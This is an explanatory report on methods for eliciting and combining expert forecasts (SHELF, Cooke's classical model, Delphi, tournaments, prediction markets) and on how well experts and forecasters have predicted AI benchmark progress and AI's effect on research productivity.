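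In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts build a probability distribution together. A facilitator trains them in probability and gives them a practice problem. They describe their expertise and evidence to each other and disclose any interests in the answer, which for a question about AI would include shares in AI companies. Each expert then writes down a minimum and a maximum, followed by a median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes is meant to keep experts from anchoring on a central guess and setting too narrow a range around it.

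The facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's numbers and shows the group all the distributions. The experts discuss why these differ and try to agree on one. The facilitator then tells them what their shared distribution implies, for example a one in ten chance of full automation before 2028, and they revise it if that sounds wrong.

Experts with very different views may never agree, so the facilitator asks them what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion and seeing all the evidence. Experts can answer this without giving up their own views. For example, someone who expects an intelligence explosion can accept that an impartial observer would take the sceptics seriously. A SHELF distribution therefore isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind. Williams and colleagues suggest that experts split between two incompatible theories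 may be more comfortable producing two distributions. Separate distributions for the "explosion" and "fizzle" views might be more informative than a compromise.

SHELF takes more organising than a questionnaire because all the experts normally meet, even when there are only a handful of questions. According to SHELF's own website, its documents and software should enable even an untrained facilitator to do a competent job.

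### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and SHELF both give a confident expert with a poor record the same standing as everyone else. The classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, weights experts by how well they answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the aim as "rational consensus", which means that the experts agree beforehand on a method for combining their answers but don't have to agree on the answers.

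Ideally, seed questions call for predictions in the experts' own field. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking in November about vaccination figures that the World Health Organization will publish in December. For AI research, the organisers could ask what time horizon METR will report for a model it is still testing.

For each question the expert gives three quantiles. The truth should have a 5% chance of being below the 5% quantile, a 50% chance of being below the 50% quantile and a 95% chance of being below the 95% quantile. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. Here are the results of two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

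| Where the true value fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Between the 5% and 50% quantiles | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50% and 95% quantiles | 4.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

Expert B is badly overconfident. Seven of the ten true values fell outside ranges that should have contained about nine of them. The calibration score turns this into a number. It is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, through bad luck, get results at least this far from the expected ones:

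calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the expected share of true values in bin i, and sᵢ is the actual share. χ² is a random quantity that follows the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Statisticians use this distribution to check whether counts fit a prediction. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum.

For Expert A the sum is

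0.1 ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.075

Multiplying Expert A's sum by 2N, which is 20, gives 1.50. A's calibration score is the chance of a chi-square value at least that large, which is about 0.68. Expert B's sum is 1.057, which gives 21.1 and a score of about 0.0001.

A's score of 0.68 means that A's results are quite ordinary for a well-calibrated expert, not that A was right 68% of the time. Hanea and Nane calculate that 0.83 is the best possible score with ten questions, and show that differences near the top mean very little. An expert's score could drop from 0.83 to 0.39 if four of their medians were exactly right, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the lower bin. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts.

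Calibration on its own would favour experts who give uselessly wide ranges, such as a speed-up of between 1 and 1,000 times. So the model also includes an information score, which for one question is

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Here rᵢ is the fraction of the full range that bin i takes up. The full range runs from the lowest 5% quantile that any expert gave to the highest 95% quantile, widened if needed to include the true value, and then extended by 10% at each end. If the full range is 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, while one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.14. An expert's overall information score is the average over all the seed questions.

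The weight combines the two scores:

weight ∝ calibration × information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off α

The organisers divide each expert's weight by the total, so that the weights add up to one, and use them to average the experts' distributions on the questions of interest. Suppose Expert A has an information score of 1 and Expert B has 3. This gap favours B more than usual, since Cooke reports that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three. B still gets only about 0.04% of the weight, and none with a cut-off of 0.01.

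Information scores affect the weights more when no expert is very poorly calibrated. TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *2.6.2 Computing information scores for questions* lists three experts' answers to five questions about Dutch food consumption. One expert gave narrow ranges that contained the truth once, another gave wide ranges that contained it four times, and the third gave ranges of intermediate width that contained it three times. Their information scores were 1.19, 0.18 and 0.46 respectively, according to TU Delft OpenCourseWare's *2.6.3 Computing the information score for experts*. Without a cut-off, the formulas above give them about 1%, 42% and 57% of the weight, so the third expert has the most influence. Five questions are too few for reliable weights, but the example shows how the formula rewards both calibration and information.

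The cut-off is meant to keep experts honest. With it and enough questions, they can get their best expected score only by giving the quantiles they believe. Organisers often set the cut-off, α, at 0.05 or 0.01, or choose the value that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Cooke says the last option typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. The others still help to set the full range, and the organisers record their reasoning. Even so, a forecast that came from two people who both happened to expect an explosion would poorly represent a divided field.

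A deeper problem is that the model assumes people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the others. That's plausible when both are about outbreaks of the same disease, but much less so when the seed questions are about next month's benchmark scores and the real question is whether AI can take over choosing research directions. Hanea and Nane warn that skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another, and they recommend asking both sets of questions in exactly the same format.

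The model also works better for quantities than for yes-or-no events, which need far more seed questions. So it would be better to ask experts how many times faster AI progress will be, rather than whether it will be at least three times as fast.

### Mean, median or log odds?

When experts give probabilities for a yes-or-no event, someone has to decide how to average them. Suppose three experts give probabilities of 2%, 10% and 60% to the earlier example, a threefold speed-up once a model can do month-long software tasks.

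The mean of 2%, 10% and 60% is 24%, and the median is 10%. You can also convert each probability p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), average those, and convert the result back. The log odds are −3.89, −2.20 and 0.41, and their average is −1.89, which corresponds to 13%.

Now suppose that the most sceptical expert says 0.1% instead of 2%:

| Rule | 2%, 10%, 60% | 0.1%, 10%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 24% | 23% |
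| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Average of log odds | 13% | 5% |

The mean hardly changes if a sceptic answers 0.1% instead of 2%, because the two are close together on the ordinary scale. In log odds, the step from 0.1% to 2% is as big as the step from 2% to 29%, so the sceptic's choice affects the average much more. This makes sense if the sceptic has good reasons for saying one in a thousand instead of one in fifty, but if they just meant "very unlikely", it gives a careless choice of number far too much influence. A single answer of exactly 0% would pull the log-odds average all the way to zero, so analysts adjust such answers slightly before averaging.

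Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, discuss the weaknesses of the two simpler rules. Means are sensitive to outliers and tend towards 50%. Medians ignore outliers, which is a mistake when the outlier is right. In the example, the choice of formula matters less than whether the 60% forecast comes from a crank or from the only person who has seen the latest model. A reader who sees only "13%" also can't tell that one of the three experts thinks the claim is probably true.

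### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people answer many questions with clear deadlines, update their answers as news comes in, and get a score when each question resolves. Experts can otherwise make confident predictions for decades without anyone checking them, a problem that a single round of elicitation can't address.

The best-known example is a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to make the best forecasts of political, economic and military events, and most of the questions resolved within a year. One question was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013. Thousands of people made more than a million forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project team won.

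Organisers can use past scores to give some people's forecasts more weight, or to group the best forecasters together. From its third year, a team that included University of Melbourne researchers put its best performers in separate groups without telling them that the groups were special. Researchers call people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments superforecasters. When people have no track record, Hanea and colleagues have tried weighting them by measures such as how narrow their ranges are, how much they change their estimates after discussion, and how many different reasons they give.

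Teams may also "extremise" the average, pushing it towards 0% or 100%. If three forecasters each know a different reason to expect an event, and each give it a 70% chance, their average is 70%. Someone who knew all three reasons would probably go higher. Hanea and colleagues correct for this by passing the average through an S-shaped curve. With the setting they used for forecasts about whether scientific findings would replicate, 70% becomes about 94%, and 30% becomes about 6%.

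That is a big adjustment, and they could tune it only because they knew the answers. It would be hard to justify for AI research automation, where many experts have looked at the same METR charts and company announcements. If three people say 70% because of one chart, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and extremising would make the group far too confident.

### Prediction markets

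In a prediction market, people bet on their forecasts. The usual contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 20 cents, a trader who thinks the event has a 35% chance expects to make 15 cents on average by buying a contract. Purchases like this push the price up, and sales by people who think the event is less likely push it down. Observers read the price as a rough probability.

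Betting gives people a financial reason to act on what they know and to avoid questions they know little about. An organiser doesn't have to choose experts or weight their answers, because traders decide how much to stake. But this gives more influence to people with more money or more appetite for risk, whether or not they know more about AI.

Prices are also harder to interpret when the answer is years away. Suppose a contract pays $1 in five years if an event happens, and traders could earn 5% a year elsewhere. Someone who is 90% sure of the event should pay at most about 71 cents, because an expected 90 cents in five years is worth only that much today. Unless the market pays interest, a price that looks like a 71% probability could therefore reflect 90% confidence. And if few people are trading, one bet can move the price a long way.

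A market can work without its traders agreeing, but the price doesn't show how their estimates differ. A price of 30 cents could mean that everyone thinks the chance is about 30%, or that half think it's 5% and the other half 55%.

### Choosing a method

Soares, Colson and colleagues, in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, compared five protocols for healthcare decisions, including versions of Delphi, IDEA, SHELF and Cooke's model, because there was no firm guidance on how to use them. For AI research automation, the choice of protocol depends largely on whether the organisers can find questions with known answers that are relevant enough to the disputed one. Without such questions, they can still use Delphi, IDEA or SHELF, but they won't know whose judgment deserves more trust.

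| Method | Agreement or visible disagreement? | Needs known answers? | Rewards accuracy? | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answers tend to converge, but the remaining spread is visible | No | No | Low: a few questionnaires and someone to summarise them |
| IDEA | Keeps disagreement visible; discussion is mainly for clearing up meanings and evidence | No, unless organisers add performance weights | Only with performance weights | Fairly low: a facilitator and several weeks of email |
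| SHELF | Aims at one agreed distribution | No | No | High per question: a facilitator, training and a group meeting |
| Cooke's classical model | Agreement on the rule only; individual answers stay on record | Yes, about ten seed questions or more | Yes, through weights | Fairly high: good seed questions, plus interviews or a workshop |
| Forecasting tournament | Individual forecasts can stay visible beside the average | Yes, once questions resolve | Yes, through scores and later weights | High: many forecasters and questions over months or years |
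| Prediction market | One price, which conceals disagreement | Yes, when contracts resolve | Yes, with money | A trading platform, enough active traders and money tied up until resolution |

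## How accurate have these methods been where the answers are known?

Most of the evidence on whether these methods work comes from subjects other than AI, such as ice sheets, food poisoning and foreign policy. The record for Cooke's classical model is unusually detailed because experts who take part must answer seed questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts faced a total of 580 seed questions from their own fields.

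### Experts' ranges are usually too narrow

About three quarters of these experts failed the model's calibration test, usually because they were overconfident. An expert fails if a well-calibrated expert would do that badly less than 5% of the time. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) lists the results for every expert and question in a 2018 study of ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. About 40% of the true values fell outside the experts' 90% ranges, when only about 10% should have. One expert's ranges missed the true value at least 12 times out of 16, while another's missed it only once or twice.

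The experts also tended to err in the same direction. On one question, the true value was below the 5% quantile given by 15 of the 20 experts. Averaging cancels errors in opposite directions, but it can't do much about an error that nearly all the experts make.

Shared errors also make the calibration test less reliable. The test treats seed questions as independent, but many ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can produce several misses. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated perfectly calibrated experts who answered related questions. The usual test rejected up to 68% of them, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

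Some of the 530 experts probably failed because of one shared surprise, but this doesn't explain away the overconfidence. Related questions make misses cluster without making them more common on average. Across 49 separate panels, about 10% of true values should still have fallen outside the 90% ranges, but Nane and Cooke show true values piling up at the extremes.

The failure rate also depends on the statistical test. Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, found that 27% of the experts passed the standard test, but as many as 62% passed one of the alternatives. That alternative is less sensitive to errors at the extremes, where overconfidence shows up, so I don't find the higher figure reassuring.

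### Do performance weights beat a plain average?

If most experts are badly calibrated and a few aren't, it makes sense to listen mainly to those few. Researchers disagree about whether organisers can identify them with about ten seed questions.

Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of the first 45 studies, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison used the same seed questions that had set the weights, and judged the results by the classical model's own score. A method that gives more weight to the experts who did best on a set of questions will naturally look good when tested on those questions.

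*Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen, 2008) tested the method on questions that weren't used to set its weights. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund because both seem hard to beat.

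Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, objected that removing a question gives more weight to the experts who got it wrong. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, so they deserve equal weight and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, and it is then tested on the removed tail.

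The example is a little unfair to Clemen because it assumes exactly equal numbers of heads and tails. Over all the sequences a fair coin could produce, removing one toss at a time gives a reasonable estimate of how the method performs on new tosses. A simpler reply is that 14 studies are too few, because even if performance weights won 80% of the time in the long run, they would win 9 or fewer out of 14 about one time in eight.

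Later tests used more studies and held back more questions:

| Test | Seed questions held back | Wins for performance weights |
|---|---|---|
| First 45 studies | None | 44 of 45 studies |
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half | 20 of 26 comparisons, two from each of 13 studies |
| Colson and Cooke | About 20%, in every combination | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About 20%, in every combination | 42 of 49 studies, including the previous 33 |

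Colson and Cooke report, however, that Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng, who also removed one question at a time, found a significant advantage in 28 studies but no significant one when they expanded the set to 40. Still, 42 wins out of 49 would be extremely unlikely if the weights made no difference.

Weighting experts by performance has a much smaller advantage over weighting them equally than the early tests suggested. In Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights on the questions used to set the weights, but only about 1.4 times as high on questions held back. In the full set of 49 studies, the figure was 1.6.

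Even that gain came from narrower ranges, not better calibration. On the held-back questions, performance-weighted forecasts had an average calibration score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so both did reasonably well, although two or three questions are too few to reveal much miscalibration. Performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to ranges about half as wide. For someone setting a safety threshold, who mainly wants to avoid being surprised, narrower ranges may not be worth a lower calibration score.

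Other measures of accuracy give performance weights some support. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of held-back predictions. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) tested a different way to combine experts, a Bayesian method, on the older database and scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. The Bayesian method beat both equal weights and the classical model more often than not, though its advantage over the classical model was weaker.

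### Are the best experts good or lucky?

Performance weights make sense only if some experts are reliably better than others. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly swapping answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per panel. If experts differed only by luck, the swaps shouldn't matter. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might explain the differences in about a fifth of panels.

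Nane and Cooke's analysis of the ice-sheet study seems to point the other way. Differences between questions explained about 55% of the variation in where the truth fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. But this calculation compares averages, and the expert who missed at least 12 times erred in both directions, so their average looks normal even though their ranges were far too narrow.

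It's harder to tell which experts in a particular panel are good. Cooke and colleagues recalculated the ice-sheet weights with every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of those eight received no weight with some sets and all of it with others. Performance weighting works on average, but a different set of seed questions could have given all the weight in this panel to a different expert.

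Clemen also asked whether the model encourages experts to answer each question honestly, since it scores a whole set of answers together. Cooke replies that scoring answers one at a time can reward the wrong person. In one example, as Nane and Cooke present it, two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. The second is poorly calibrated: it rains on 1% of the days when the second says anything from 5% to 45%, and on 99% of the days when the second says anything from 55% to 95%. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, the first scores 0.17 and the second 0.09.

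Cooke and Nane see this as a flaw in the Brier score. But the second forecaster knows almost exactly which days will be wet, and anyone who had seen their record could correct their probabilities, so most people would rather use that forecaster to plan a picnic. Which expert is better depends on whether you need probabilities that match how often events happen or need to tell one case from another.

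### Averaging and discussion

The way organisers average experts' estimates can matter more than which experts they trust. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' full distributions instead, the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

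Across all the studies, averaging experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as averaging their whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as averaging the distributions with performance weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for their uncertainty and including it in the average. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%.

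Averaging the ends of experts' ranges is a worse mistake. In the earlier SHELF example, one expert's range was 2027 to 2029 and the other's was 2040 to 2050. Averaging the ends gives a range of about 2034 to 2040, which neither expert believes.

Group averages also do well in tests of IDEA. In the Great Barrier Reef study described earlier, Hemming and colleagues randomly assigned the 76 participants to eight groups. The groups' combined estimates almost always beat those of individuals, and both improved in the second round. Because all the groups followed the same procedure, the study can't separate the benefit of discussion from that of simply thinking again.

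Discussion could also do harm by making everyone wrong in the same way. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues examined this in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, using data from the IARPA tournament, where 150 people used IDEA over four years to answer 155 questions, though nobody answered more than 96. The correlation between participants' answers was effectively the same before and after discussion. IDEA's developers also report in *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* that the method has helped people predict which research findings will replicate.

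The evidence on Delphi is older. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed it in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, also with two ties, but had no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Hanea and colleagues note that answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and that experts seem to need each other's reasons as well as their numbers to improve.

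### Forecasting politics

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known evidence against trusting experts working alone. Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts over about two decades from 284 professional commentators and advisers on politics and economics. Simple rules that extended recent trends were more accurate than the experts. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, especially on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. This is a reason to doubt confident predictions that AI research will follow the "explosion" picture or that it will fizzle.

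Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, which showed that people can do better. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams. Barbara Mellers and colleagues reported in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014) that both training and teamwork improved accuracy. Welton Chang and colleagues found in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%.

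The project also put its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams, which did even better. Colson and Cooke remark that this amounts to giving the other 98% no weight, so it supports performance weighting in a very different setting. But the elite forecasters weren't chosen at random, so their teams' success reflects both their skill and the benefits of working together.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues compared prediction markets with direct forecasts in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events, some by trading and others by stating probabilities. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then adjusted the average to correct its calibration. Their advantage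 was largest early in long-running questions, which is when a forecast about AI would be most useful.

### What a threshold for AI research automation lacks

Overconfidence and the benefits of averaging appear in almost all of this work. Picking out good forecasters also helps, but it takes many similar questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested Cooke's weights on a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the weights gave 85.85% accuracy, slightly worse than a rival "global" weighting. Accuracy rose to 87.42% with fifty seed questions, better than the global weighting.

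There are nowhere near fifty cases similar to a threshold claim. AI has never taken over AI research, so nobody has a record of predicting it. Seed questions about METR's next time horizon or the next capabilities index score wouldn't be independent, because the answers all depend on the same progress in AI models. Calleo shows that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them will provide less information than about 15 independent questions.

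Tournament forecasters also got clear answers, usually within a year, to questions such as whether a government had released a prisoner. Some threshold claims have deadlines that short, but their outcomes are much harder to establish. For example, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed included a guess about how much of the acceleration AI had caused. When an outcome depends on a guess like that, two forecasters who disagreed could both claim to have been right.

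Past accuracy is a good guide to future accuracy only while conditions stay roughly the same. Economists who combine forecasts have found that a simple average is often more accurate than one with carefully estimated weights, partly because the forecasters' relative accuracy changes over time. Automating AI research would change the process that experts are trying to predict. A forecaster who did well by extending the trend in time horizons could be badly wrong if AI speeds up its own development, or if a shortage of chips slows progress.

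Experts are probably overconfident about AI too, because overconfidence appears in so many fields and nothing about AI research seems likely to prevent it. Experts' ranges have usually been too narrow, even on questions from their own fields that other people could already answer. That record is a reason not to dismiss Lifland's 80% range for the automated coder, which ran from 2027 to 2085 in December 2025, as too wide to be useful.

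## How well have forecasters predicted AI progress and its effect on research?

Since 2022, hundreds of people have made forecasts about AI that can now be checked, mostly about benchmark scores. There is less evidence on how well people judge AI's effect on their own work, and most of it comes from METR's experiments with software developers.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they worked through four stages, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released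 ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
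| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Progress was much faster than either group expected. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, a year after the first gold-level results.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because they all depended on language models improving faster than people expected. If the results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters'. For any single result, the ratio is between two and four.

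Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. This may be because the superforecasters expected less technological change than the experts did in both fields, which hurt them on AI but helped them on climate. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

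Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat educated members of the public, but did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still no better than extending the trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which favored the rules. Still, the results give some support for extrapolating METR's time horizons instead of asking experts to predict them a year ahead, but there is no comparable trend to extrapolate for AI replacing researchers.

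The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk. Adopting the views of the people who did best on the 38 questions therefore can't settle the argument about where AI is heading. Some longer-range questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

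### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's next project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks forecasters new questions every month for three years, starting in June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The institute reports that 41 of the panel's 76 computer scientists are professors. The institute revised its *Introducing LEAP* after a reader found an error in how one of the questions was framed.

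In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. Because the forecast was for the best score, the result for 2026 can't be lower than 33%.

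That 33% was 5 problems out of 15, so each problem counts for almost seven percentage points, and the experts had in effect predicted two. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty. A reader of the institute's post also pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, and three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The forecast was clearly too low, but the result is weaker evidence of AI improvement than a jump from 7% to 33% would suggest.

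The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons are more relevant to AI research automation. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

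The experts probably took the trend into account. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months, close to the average pace from 2019 to 2025. At the more recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach about 7.6 hours by the end of the year, so an extrapolation depends on how much of the past the forecaster uses.

AI's 80% horizon has almost certainly passed 3.4 hours by now. If the five-day jobs in METR's November update represent the strongest models' 50% horizon, the formula from the first section gives them an 80% horizon of about 4 hours when β is 0.6 and 10 hours when β is 1. That range includes eight hours, which the median expert expected AI to reach in 2030 and the median superforecaster in 2028. But METR has changed its tasks since the survey. The measurements are also rough enough to matter in a close case. ErnestScribbler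 found that accounting for people's failed attempts at the tasks raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A correction of that size to the 80% horizon would have put Mythos Preview past 3.4 hours in May.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters aren't always too low. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe a survey that the AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. It had 421 respondents, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. They were fairly junior and expected fast progress: half thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The results come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*:

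| Measure at the end of 2025 | Value given to respondents | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
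| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts of benchmark scores were good, with one overestimate and two underestimates of more than ten points. But some respondents had extra information, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. The combined FrontierMath forecast of 40%, which was accurate, included both people who had seen o3's score and people who hadn't.

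Some well-known forecasters who expected fast progress overestimated benchmark scores. The AI Futures Project predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Daniel Kokotajlo came 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest survey and did worst on RE-Bench, where progress was slower than Kokotajlo forecast, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, overestimated nearly every benchmark but expected revenue of only about $17 billion.

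Forecasters underestimated revenue, which is some evidence against the idea that AI does well on tests but isn't much use. Part of the error came from the survey's out-of-date starting figure, since the true one was about $6.4 billion, but revenue still grew 4.8-fold in a year, so customers evidently found AI useful enough to pay for. Revenue doesn't show whether AI can do research, however, and neither does RE-Bench on its own.

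RE-Bench gives 0 to the starting code for each task and 1 to a strong reference solution. The median human expert scored 0.66 in eight hours, and the 90th percentile was 1.22. So the winning score of 1.13, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro achieved on five of the seven tasks, was close to what top engineers can do in a day. But at the end of 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored 0.61, nearly matching the median expert, and no lab could have replaced its engineers with it. Claude had 128 half-hour attempts at each task, and a program then picked the best one. Researchers rarely have a program that can pick the best of 128 ideas. Epoch AI also points out that the tasks give quick feedback and require little parallel work, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code.

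The survey also included a few questions about thresholds, which were harder to resolve than the FrontierMath forecasts. Respondents forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers in four areas. They gave a 65% chance that the rating for autonomy would rise, and it did. But OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category when it rewrote its framework in April 2025, so the question about persuasion could not be resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected the same for the question about chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because OpenAI had changed how it tracked them. Epoch AI later counted that question as a yes.

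### Developers misjudged their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test how well people who use AI can judge how much it helps them. In the trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 tasks in established open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

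Before they started, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%. AI had actually made the tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by about half.

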